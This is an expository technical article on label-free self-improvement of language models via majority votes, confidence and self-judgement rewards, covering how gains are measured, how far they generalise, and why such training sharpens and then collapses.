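# Self-improvement from a model's own feedback: how far it goes and whether its reasoning gains carry beyond the training domain

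## Training a model to reason, with and without an answer key

The standard way to train a language model to reason better is to have it attempt problems and reward the attempts that reach a known answer. Methods for self-improvement from a model's own feedback compute the reward without a known answer, using only the model's outputs or internal probabilities, for example how often its answers to the same question agree. Such a reward is the model's *own signal*.

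Work on the idea goes back to 2022, but most of it is very recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, 340 of them about training. It found that similar names ("self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play") cover very different ambitions. Opinion on how far such training can go has swung widely, even within one group of researchers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote that it enables "unbounded lifelong learning". A year later, Yuxin Zuo was also an author of *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which held that rewards drawn from the model itself are "limited by what the model already knows".

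### A model as odds over answers

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In sampling, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. Asking the same question ten times may therefore produce ten different responses. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead, so it gives the same response every time.

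Models tend to do better on reasoning problems when they write out their working before the answer, which is called chain of thought. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a family that orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees at a restaurant and tips 20%. Of three sampled responses, two reach $108, and the third leaves out the appetizer and gets $96.

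Many different workings lead to $108, and adding up the probabilities of all of them gives the probability of the answer itself. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, write this as

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

where x is the question, r a piece of reasoning and y the final answer. For any one question, then, the model amounts to a set of odds: say 65% on $108, 20% on $96, and the rest scattered over other sums. Training a model to reason means shifting those odds.

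The choice of starting model matters. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to do what a user asks. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model, hypothesizing that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model tries. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, chose instruction-tuned models because their model has to judge solutions as well as write them.

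Gains measured from a base model can overstate how much its reasoning improved. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained a base model of 1.5 billion parameters whose output had been mostly repetition. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 0.2% to 71.1% when it was trained on its own confidence and to 74.7% when it was trained on true answers. Much of either gain probably came from the model starting to give readable answers.

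### The training loop

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name GRPO, runs as follows.

1. Take a question and sample a group of responses to it. DeepSeek-AI used 16.
2. Compare each final answer with the answer key and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, run the code against a set of tests.
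3. Subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek-AI trained the model for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, and added a second reward for keeping to a set format. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in a single try rose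 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Training without an answer key requires changing only the scoring in step 2. The score can come from the model's own signals, such as its confidence, its judgments of its own work, or agreement among its answers. Zuo and colleagues use agreement. They treat the most frequent answer in the group as correct (a *pseudo-label*) and give 1 to every response that matches it. Suppose that, of the 16 responses in the earlier example, 4 are right, 7 share the same wrong answer, and 5 are scattered. Under the vote, the 7 wrong responses now each have an advantage of +1.13 and the 4 right ones −0.88. Training on this question therefore favors the wrong answer, and nothing in the loop can reveal the error.

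A *closed loop* is a set-up with a model, at most a list of unlabelled questions, and no outside check on the answers. An *outside check* is anything independent of the model that can show whether an answer is correct, such as a program interpreter, a proof checker, the rules of a game or a body of text. The fair comparison for a closed loop is *oracle training*, which is the same training but with true answers as the reward.

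Researchers train models without an answer key partly because answer keys are expensive. Zhao and colleagues point out that mathematics needs experts to write solutions, and that code needs thorough test suites and somewhere to run them. Reliable answers also become hard to get at any price, He and colleagues add, as models reach or pass human expertise in a specialised field. Where labels are merely expensive, the model's own signal may be a worthwhile substitute if it gives most of the benefit of true answers. Where nobody has the answers, that signal has to work on problems at the edge of the model's ability, where its majority answer is least trustworthy.

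### Counting successes

Three measures recur in this literature, and they can disagree about the same model. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Maj@k is the accuracy when the most frequent of k sampled answers counts as the model's answer. Take three problems and ten sampled answers to each:

| Problem | Right answers | Most frequent answer | pass@1 | maj@10 | pass@10 |
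|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | right | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 3 of 10 | wrong (5 of 10) | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0 of 10 | wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | 30% | 33% | 67% |

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k when k is smaller than the number of samples n. If c of the n answers are right, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For problem B and k = 5, that is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The gap between one try and many can be wide. The paper's programming model, Codex, solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

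Unlike taking a vote, picking the one right answer out of a hundred requires an answer key, so pass@k measures what the model can produce rather than what a user would get from it. If training made the model always give its most frequent answer to each question, pass@1 in the table would rise from 30% to 33% and pass@10 would fall from 67% to 33%, so whether the model had improved would depend on the metric.

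The choice of measure also affects how training on a model's own votes compares with training on true answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained one base model twice on identical questions, once with true answers and once with majority votes, and tested both versions on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After 20 steps, accuracy on a single answer had risen by 26.2 points with true answers and 23.7 with votes. Accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples (Maj@64) had risen by 9.9 points with true answers and 2.6 with votes. Training on votes therefore produced about nine-tenths of the gain from true answers on the first measure and about a quarter on the second. The runs were short and used one model, but they are a good reason to check which measure is used in any claim that training without labels "matches" training with them.

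### From filtered answers to no answers

The first version of the method used an answer key. In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning for each question in a dataset. They kept only the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%.

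The loop then stalled because, as the 16-response example suggests, a problem the model never solves contributes nothing. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed and asked for reasoning that led there, which raised accuracy to 72.5%. This depends on the answer key even more than the filter does. They also briefly noted that a majority vote over several samples might replace the key, allowing the method to run on questions alone.

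Huang and colleagues did this later the same year with a far larger model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. They sampled 32 responses to each question and fine-tuned the model on those that gave the majority answer, whether or not it was correct. The method relied on the fact that answers with many votes were usually correct. Wrong majorities tended to be small, so they added little to the training data. Accuracy rose on all six datasets, by between 1.1 points (ARC-Challenge, science questions) and 7.7 points (GSM8K, from 74.4% to 82.1%).

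Those figures compare votes before and after training. For single responses, the GSM8K gain was much larger, from 56.5% to 73.5%, just short of the untrained model's score by voting. On three of the six datasets, a single response after training beat the vote before it, so training did more than teach the model to give in one response the answer it would previously have reached by voting. The main comparisons were with the untrained model and earlier published systems. They show that a model's own signals can help it improve, but not how much more it would gain from training with the true answers.

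### Four distances

A gain on the training questions is of limited interest. Tests of whether it carries over use four kinds of problem, listed here from most to least similar to the training problems: unseen problems of the same kind, harder problems, different tasks in the same field, and problems in a different subject. Papers use the label "out-of-domain", or the similar label "out-of-distribution", for all four.

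| Distance | Training | Test | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen, same kind | One MATH-500 problem at a time | Two other MATH-500 problems (He and colleagues) | out-of-distribution |
| Harder | Logic puzzles with 2–3 people | The same puzzles with 6–8 people (Qi and colleagues) | out-of-distribution |
| Different task, same field | Six reasoning datasets, including science questions | StrategyQA, another commonsense test (Huang and colleagues) | out-of-domain |
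| Different subject | Competition mathematics | Programming (Zhao and colleagues) | out-of-domain |

In the logic puzzles, called Knights and Knaves, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In an example from *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. The difficulty is easy to control by changing the number of people, with no change to the rules. Two people allow four combinations of roles, and eight people allow 256. Sums can similarly be made harder by using longer numbers. Zelikman and colleagues tested their model on additions of nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any in training, and called these out-of-distribution too.

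Grouping test tasks that are close to the training data with ones that are far from it can make a result look more general than it is. Huang and colleagues tested PaLM on six benchmarks under the heading "Out-Of-Domain", but they describe only three (AQUA, StrategyQA and RTE) as significantly different from the training tasks. PaLM gained 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 points on those three, and between 3.8 and 10.4 points on the other three, which are closer to the training data. An average can also hide a loss. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a small Gemma model trained on data it had generated from the topics of three benchmarks. Its out-of-domain average rose by 0.8 points, while its MATH-500 score fell by 4.9.

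### Three separate questions

Whether training a model on its own signals helps, where the improvement stops, and whether the gains carry over to other domains are separate questions, and each needs its own comparison. The first only requires comparing the model's scores before and after training. In a closed loop, Qi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Gemma model went from 31.0% on Knights and Knaves to 44.8% at best, so training helped in that case.

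The second needs a specific level, because "ceiling" could mean the untrained model's majority vote, its pass@k, or the result of oracle training. In the same experiments, oracle training reached 53.3%, and the closed loop ended below that.

The third also requires oracle training, with both models tested at the same distance from the training problems. A small gain on a distant subject is weak evidence about a model's own signals if training on true answers would have produced an equally small gain. The result on the training subject can't replace this test, because the order of the two models can reverse on another subject. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with its own confidence as the signal scored a few points below the oracle-trained model on mathematics tests but above it on programming tests.

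## Which signals are the model's own

Any score that ranks some responses to a question above others can serve as a reward in training. A model can supply such a score in three ways: its token probabilities measure how certain it was while writing, repeated sampling measures how often its answers agree, and it can grade its own responses when prompted. Researchers call all three "unsupervised" or "label-free", but they also use those terms for methods that rely on a program interpreter or a second model, so the terms alone don't show whether the feedback comes only from the model being trained.

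### Certainty

At each position in a response, the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. Certainty rewards measure how concentrated that probability is. He and colleagues list several, including the four below. T is the number of tokens in the response, pₜ the set of probabilities at position t, and yₜ the token the program picked there.

| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
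| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) | Intuitor |
| Negative token entropy | (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j) log pₜ(j) | EM-RL, RENT |
| Mean log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | EM-RL |
| Sequence probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | RLSC |

U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. For a vocabulary of V tokens, KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σⱼ log(V · pⱼ). This is zero when the model has no preference among tokens and grows as the probabilities become more uneven. Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, samples seven responses to a question, computes the self-certainty of each, and calculates the advantages from those values instead of right-or-wrong marks.

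The measures in the first two rows, entropy and self-certainty, can disagree even though they look equivalent. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens. At one position it puts 85% on one token and 5% on each of the others. At another it puts 49.9% on each of two tokens and 0.1% on each of the other two. The first position is more certain by entropy (0.59 against 0.71, where lower means more certain), but the second is more certain by self-certainty (2.42 against 0.90, where higher means more certain). This happens because the self-certainty formula responds most strongly to tokens that the model considers very unlikely. A model that is undecided between two continuations can therefore still have high self-certainty.

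The signals in the last two rows use only the probabilities of the tokens in the response. Sequence probability multiplies these together, which favors short responses. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, while a hundred tokens at 95% each have a joint probability of only 0.6%, even though each token is more probable. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes this bias.

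Zhao and colleagues chose confidence because models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks, and higher confidence often goes with being right. None of the four formulas uses the final answer, so they apply even where answers are hard to compare. But a fluent response can also score well despite one bad step. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, point out that averaging can let high certainty in some parts of a response hide uncertainty in others. Their method sorts the tokens of each response from most to least certain, averages self-certainty within several windows along that ranking, and compares responses window by window. A response earns 1 if it wins enough windows against at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise, which makes the test of certainty stricter but still doesn't check whether the response is correct.

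### Agreement

Zuo and colleagues use a plurality vote as the reward, so the most frequent answer wins even if fewer than half of the responses give it. They sample 64 responses for the vote and train on 32 of them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward, but with the same 32 responses for the vote and for training. Responses without a readable answer do not count in the vote, and the program skips a question if none of its responses has one.

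A vote treats an answer with 9 supporters out of 32 and an answer with none in the same way if a third answer has 10. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), describes a softer version called EMPO. It sorts the responses into clusters with the same meaning and rewards each response with the size of its cluster divided by the number of responses:

r(yᵢ) = (size of yᵢ's cluster) / G

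where G is the number of responses in the group. For mathematics, a few text-matching rules are enough to form the clusters. For free-form answers, a small language model can decide whether two responses imply each other. EMPO also skips questions on which the clusters are very scattered, because the answers are then unreliable, and questions on which they already nearly all agree.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues formally against the plain majority vote that its 0-or-1 reward cannot carry more information about correctness than the sampled answer itself. This is true of any score computed from the answer, so the inequality alone is no reason to prefer a reward based on cluster sizes. The practical objection is better, because on hard problems the right answer is often not the most frequent one, and the vote then discards it entirely.

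Taking more samples fixes only some of these errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a vote into two parts. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong one 35% of the time. A vote over eight samples will often be wrong, but a vote over ten thousand almost never will be. If the percentages are swapped, more samples only make the wrong label more certain. In general, nothing inside the loop can identify this second kind of error, and the paper's method is meant only to limit the damage from the first.

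### Self-judgement

The third kind of signal is a verdict that the model writes when prompted. In *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prompted the model to judge whether answers to reasoning problems were correct, which gave a reward of 0 or 1. For translations and summaries, they prompted it to give a score from 1 to 10. A frozen copy of the original model did the marking, so that the standard would not shift during training.

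They justified the method by arguing that evaluating text is easier than producing it. They asked FLAN-T5 models to write a sentence using given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and then to say whether the sentence met the requirement. The models judged sentences more accurately than they wrote them, by about 15 points in the smaller sizes. But this comparison favors judging, because a model that called every sentence correct would match the writing accuracy, and one that rejected every sentence would exceed it whenever fewer than half the sentences were good. In a more direct test, they let the model try again whenever it rejected its first answer. Accuracy rose on 11 of 12 reasoning tasks, by between 0.2 and 5.3 points.

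A single verdict is noisy, so Qi and colleagues ask for several. If Zⱼ is 1 when the j-th verdict is "correct" and 0 otherwise, the score of a response is

p̂ = (1/n) Σⱼ Zⱼ

Qi and colleagues accept the response if p̂ is at least a threshold τ, reject it if 1 − p̂ is at least τ, and drop it otherwise. With ten verdicts and τ = 0.7, they accept a response with seven or more "correct" verdicts, reject one with three or fewer, and drop one with four to six. A higher threshold makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. They then pair accepted responses with rejected ones and train the model to make the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one. They use this method, direct preference optimization, instead of computing advantages.

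### Eight answers, three rewards

The three kinds of signal can reward different responses to the same question. In this hypothetical example, the model gives eight responses to the restaurant bill question from the previous section, where the right answer is $108. Three get $108, four forget the appetizer and get $96, and one forgets the tip and gets $90. The self-certainty scores and verdicts in the table are invented. The advantages follow from them by the usual calculation, and the last column shows what oracle training would do.

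| Response | Answer | Self-certainty (advantage) | Vote (advantage) | "Correct" verdicts out of 10 (τ = 0.7) | True answer (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $108 | 14 (−0.34) | 0 (−1) | 9, accept | 1 (+1.29) |
| 2 | $108 | 18 (+1.03) | 0 (−1) | 8, accept | 1 (+1.29) |
| 3 | $108 | 12 (−1.03) | 0 (−1) | 5, drop | 1 (+1.29) |
| 4 | $96 | 17 (+0.69) | 1 (+1) | 6, drop | 0 (−0.77) |
| 5 | $96 | 13 (−0.69) | 1 (+1) | 3, reject | 0 (−0.77) |
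| 6 | $96 | 15 (0) | 1 (+1) | 7, accept | 0 (−0.77) |
| 7 | $96 | 11 (−1.37) | 1 (+1) | 2, reject | 0 (−0.77) |
| 8 | $90 | 20 (+1.71) | 0 (−1) | 1, reject | 0 (−0.77) |

The three rewards do not agree on a single response. Self-certainty most strongly rewards response 8, whose error no other response shares. The vote rewards all four $96 responses. The verdicts are the most accurate here, but they still accept response 6. EMPO's cluster sizes would also favor the $96 responses, but they would give the $108 responses an advantage of −0.26 instead of the vote's −1, and response 8 an advantage of −2.32.

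With other invented numbers, a different reward would be best. Self-certainty depends on how the model wrote each response, so unlike the vote, it can distinguish between two responses with the same answer. Verdicts can also distinguish between them, but only as well as the model can spot the mistake.

### Outside checks

An outside check can correct a wrong answer even when all of the model's own signals agree on it. He and colleagues describe two sources of such checks, one of which is computation. An interpreter can run a program against tests, and Lean, a proof checker, can confirm every step of a formal proof. The rules of a puzzle or game determine whether a move or solution is legal. Finding an integral can be hard, but a computer can check a proposed answer by evaluating it at a few points. He and colleagues stress that such checks do not weaken as the model improves.

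The other source is unlabelled text. A training program can hide the next word of a document, have the model reason about what it will be, and reward a correct prediction. This requires no labelling, but the answer still comes from the document's author. Other methods turn question-and-answer pages from the web into multiple-choice problems.

Outside checks also have gaps. A test suite catches only the errors its tests cover, and Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement but doesn't check whether that statement matches the intended question. Outside checks can be combined with the model's own signals. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds a tool's checks to the vote among the model's answers, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

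### Hard cases

Several methods are close to the boundary between a model's own signals and external ones. In Absolute Zero, a self-play method from 2025, a model writes and solves programming tasks without human-written problems. But the method runs Python code to confirm that each task is valid and to check the answer, so the model gets information about what programs do that does not depend on its own judgment. Qi and colleagues therefore separate it from closed-loop methods.

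Similarly, a program that plays chess against itself needs no labelled positions, but the rules determine who won, regardless of how highly the program rated its moves.

A list of questions is harder to classify. Under the definition that Qi and colleagues use, a closed loop may include one, but human-written questions carry information even without answers. Someone has usually made sure that each question is solvable, has a single answer and is of a suitable difficulty. A vote makes little sense unless the question has a single answer. Zuo and colleagues train on the test questions themselves, one benchmark at a time. Zhang and colleagues keep training and test questions separate, but they filtered their free-form training questions, removing those with very long reference answers and those on which a 70-billion-parameter model wrote more than 4,096 tokens. Neither filter reveals an answer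 to the model being trained, but both use outside information to find easier questions.

Correct answers can also influence the results through the choice of when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small labelled validation set to find the point at which accuracy peaks. The reward still comes from the model, but the reported score then depends partly on those labels. Lu and colleagues report scores for both the last version of each model and the version that did best in validation, which gives a sense of how much this choice matters. For Qwen3-1.7B, the last version averaged 45.3% over 12 benchmarks and the best in validation averaged 46.6%. For another model, the last version was marginally better.

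EMPO uses a small helper model to form its clusters. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does not compromise the method, because the helper is never used to judge whether an answer is correct. That seems fair, although the helper does bring in outside knowledge of which sentences mean the same thing. Voting among several different models departs more clearly from a model's own feedback, since one model's knowledge can correct another's mistakes.

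Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also use no labels in *SARL*, but their reward is further removed from the model's own signals. They split the reasoning into steps, group similar steps using a separate embedding model, and draw a graph that links two groups whenever a step in one directly follows a step in the other. The reward is ½C + 1/(1 + L), where C measures how tightly neighboring groups interconnect and L is the average distance between groups. A response with three groups of steps, all directly linked to each other, earns the maximum reward of 1 whether or not its answer is correct. The formula comes from research linking such structure to accurate reasoning, so it reflects a human hypothesis about what good reasoning looks like.

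SARL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.5% to 72.2%. Training on true answers gave 71.7%, EMPO 71.5% and majority voting 71.1%. Because these very different rewards gave results within about a point of one another, the experiment provides little evidence about which is best.

### Where self-verification belongs

Researchers also disagree about how to classify self-judgement. He et al. call certainty and agreement "intrinsic" rewards and call rewards from text or computation "external". They class self-verification as external because checking an answer is easier than finding one. They test it on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The player has to search for the right expression but can check it with one calculation. But in their experiment the model does that calculation itself.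 It is prompted to judge whether the expression is valid and equals the target, and its output of "true" or "false" becomes the reward.

With this method, base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters reached higher accuracy than with mean log-probability as the reward, and an instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model went from just above 60% to over 80%. The share of rewards that matched the truth dipped early in training, then recovered and stayed above one half.

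Qi and colleagues count the same kind of verdict as closed-loop. They write that without code execution or test cases, the verifier is "bounded by the base model's latent capabilities". They classify rewards by what does the checking, while He and colleagues classify them by whether checking is easier than solving.

The second question is better for deciding what a model can gain without outside information. He and colleagues trust external rewards because a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves and a proof checker does not hallucinate. Neither reason applies to a model's verdict. In their own experiment, the base model learned with one wording of the verification prompt and failed with another, whereas an interpreter has no such sensitivity. Easier checking is also a poor dividing line because it would make majority votes external too. Shafayat and colleagues justify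 voting in the same terms, arguing that picking the most common answer is more reliable than producing a single one.

He and colleagues have a point about Countdown. If a model can do the arithmetic almost perfectly, its verdict is nearly as good as a calculator's, so it hardly matters which one checks the answer. But models are not always that reliable at checking answers, and Qi and colleagues found that even a 27-billion-parameter model struggled to verify solutions.

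The meaning of each paper's "ceiling" depends on which signals the paper counts as the model's own. He and colleagues write that intrinsic rewards are bounded by what the model already knows, and this claim covers certainty and agreement. They class self-verification as external, so the Countdown result does not count against the claim. If we count the model's verdicts as its own signal, the same result shows a closed loop that kept improving, and the claim no longer covers every reward that comes from the model. It remains unclear how much better verdicts are than the model's other signals, because the Countdown experiment compared them only with mean log-probability, not with voting.

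Qi and colleagues define a closed loop broadly enough to include votes and certainty, but they train only on the model's verdicts on its own answers. They usually find a gap of 8 to 13 points between this closed-loop training and oracle training, which uses true answers. The gap therefore measures how well a model can learn from marking its own answers to logic puzzles, and they say they are not looking for the ultimate ceiling of every form of self-improvement. The limit that He and colleagues describe concerns what the model knew before training, so evidence for that limit is not automatically evidence for the gap, or vice versa.

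## How training on its own confidence first raises and then lowers accuracy

When a model trains on its own votes or confidence, its accuracy usually rises for a while, often as fast as it would with true answers. Accuracy then falls while the reward the model gives itself keeps rising, which researchers call *collapse*. He et al. attribute both the rise and the fall to *sharpening*, in which training moves probability onto the answers the model already favors, whether right or wrong. Their derivation, which uses the majority vote, explains the rise well but the fall less well.

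### How the leading answer takes over

Reinforcement learning often balances a high reward against drift from a reference copy of the model. For a question x, it looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y, π_ref is the reference copy, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The solution has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

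Each response's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Under a majority vote the reward is 1 or 0, so the factor is either e^(1/β) or 1. Let p be the probability of the majority answer before training, summed over all the workings that lead to it. Its new probability is

p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

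This multiplies the odds on that answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. Suppose the model gives its leading answer 40% of the time and a second answer 35% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training reaches its optimum and that the new model becomes the reference for the next round.

| Round | Leading answer | Second answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
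| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The formula does not depend on which answer is true. Over three rounds, accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the leading answer is right and falls from 35% to 4% if the second answer is right.

He and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, p converges to 1 geometrically. If every round reaches its optimum, each round eventually multiplies the gap between p and 1 by e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 in the example. In the limit, the model gives only the answer that won the first vote, though it can still reach that answer by different workings, in the same proportions as the starting model.

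The leading answer in the example can rise past 0.64 because the reference is reset after each round. With a fixed reference and β = 1, it would stop there. In practice, β is so small that a fixed reference does little to prevent collapse. He et al. tested β = 0.005, at which the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of e^200, so the leading answer's probability would stop rising only when it was almost exactly 1. In their majority-vote runs, this penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

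### The two assumptions

Real training takes one small step at a time instead of running each round to its optimum. He and colleagues model this with a step efficiency η between 0 and 1:

p(next) = p + η · (p* − p)

With η = 0.1, the first step in the example raises the leading answer's probability from 0.40 to only 0.424. The theorem assumes "effective learning", meaning that p rises at every step. That alone is too weak, since a sequence such as 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, ... can rise forever without passing 0.50. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that η never drops below some fixed positive minimum.

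The other assumption is that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues checked both assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems separately, with 1,024 sampled responses in each vote. The majority answer's probability rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. It increased at each of the first ten steps, the ones they list individually, and no other answer overtook the majority answer.

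However, He and colleagues used only eight samples per vote in their main experiments. In the example above, if the remaining 25% is scattered over many answers, a vote over eight samples picks the leading answer outright about 49% of the time, picks the second answer about 36% of the time, and ties otherwise. If the second answer wins a few votes by chance early in training, it could therefore overtake the leading answer.

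Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. They study questions whose answers are single tokens, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test. If the model treats each answer separately, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

Φᶜ( g / (σ · √η) )

where Φᶜ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The gap g is the logarithm of the ratio between the two leading probabilities, σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and η here is the effective step size. A tie gives each answer an even chance, while a wide gap or small steps favor the leader. In one simulated question with ten options and eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the runs.

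A language model's answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of the others. If the leading answer is closely linked to the losing ones, it becomes less likely along with them. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training three models on multiple-choice questions and used them to predict which answer would win. Their predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

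The model settles on an answer early in training. Hwang and colleagues count a question as decided once one answer reaches 95%, and in the question sets that they kept training on for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. The theorem therefore seems right that one answer takes over, but its assumption that the initial majority answer must win seems wrong, because noise can make a correct answer win from second place or lose from first. Long written reasoning may behave differently from single-token answers.

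The theorem covers only votes. For rewards that always rise with a response's probability, such as mean log-probability, He and colleagues sketch a proof. With mean log-probability, the optimal update raises the probability of a T-token response to the power 1 + 1/(βT) and then rescales, which widens every gap between responses of equal length. The sketch does not cover self-certainty, because an improbable response can also have high self-certainty.

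### What the starting model has to know

The earlier theoretical paper *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening more broadly, as any process that tilts a model toward responses that the model itself rewards more highly. This improves accuracy only if the responses with higher rewards also tend to be better. In that case, the model has what the paper calls "hidden knowledge", meaning that it can recognize good responses by its own measure, but finding them takes a lot of computation.

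Suppose a model starts a response with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A, two endings are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 30%. After B, there is only one ending, so that response has a probability of 40%, the highest of the three. Greedy decoding picks A first, so it never produces the most likely response. Sampling many responses and comparing their probabilities would find it, and training on it lets the model produce it directly.

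How many samples this takes depends on how much probability the model already gives its favorite response. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, measure this with

κ = E[ 1 / π(y* | x) ]

where y* is the model's most probable response to question x and the average runs over questions. If the favorite always has a probability of 50%, κ is 2. If it has 200 tokens with a probability of 95% each, κ is about 28,500. On the hardest problems, the failure rate after one round of training on n samples is at least on the order of

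√( κ · log|Π| / n )

where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose among. A hesitant starting model therefore needs a great many samples. Repeating the process helps, because the effect of the starting κ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

Fu and colleagues describe this as overcoming poor initialization. But by their definition, training fails on a question only if the model gives its most likely response a probability of at most one half, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer counts as a success. More rounds of training can make up for low initial confidence, but this result gives no reason to expect them to make up for confidence in wrong answers.

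### The rise and fall in training

Shafayat and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes as the reward, a method they call Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). They trained separately on MATH, old AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems. At its peak, accuracy on three other sets of competition problems was roughly double its starting level. Training on MATH or AIME produced a peak that essentially matched the one from oracle training.

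SRT and oracle training improved at a similar rate on DAPO at first. SRT peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of oracle training's final performance, and then deteriorated, while oracle training kept improving slowly. SRT on MATH also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes through the questions. At the point of collapse, the training reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting version. Its responses became strings of almost random tokens followed by the same final answer, whatever the question.

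He et al. found a similar pattern with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also trained on DAPO. Majority-vote training matched or beat oracle training early on, then declined. To follow the decline, they tracked *reward accuracy*, the share of responses for which the vote and the true answer give the same reward. This can stay above zero even when the vote is wrong. If 7 of 16 responses share a wrong answer, 4 are right and 5 give various other wrong answers, those 5 still correctly get a reward of 0, so reward accuracy is 31%. Once all 16 agree on the wrong answer, reward accuracy is zero.

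They then looked for settings that would prevent the decline. Lower sampling temperatures, which make responses less varied, destabilized training. Updating the model many times on the same batch of responses was worse, and in the most extreme case training collapsed within 20 steps. Using more responses per vote also made training collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. More responses make the vote a better measure of the model's most likely answer, but they also make training push toward that answer more consistently. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

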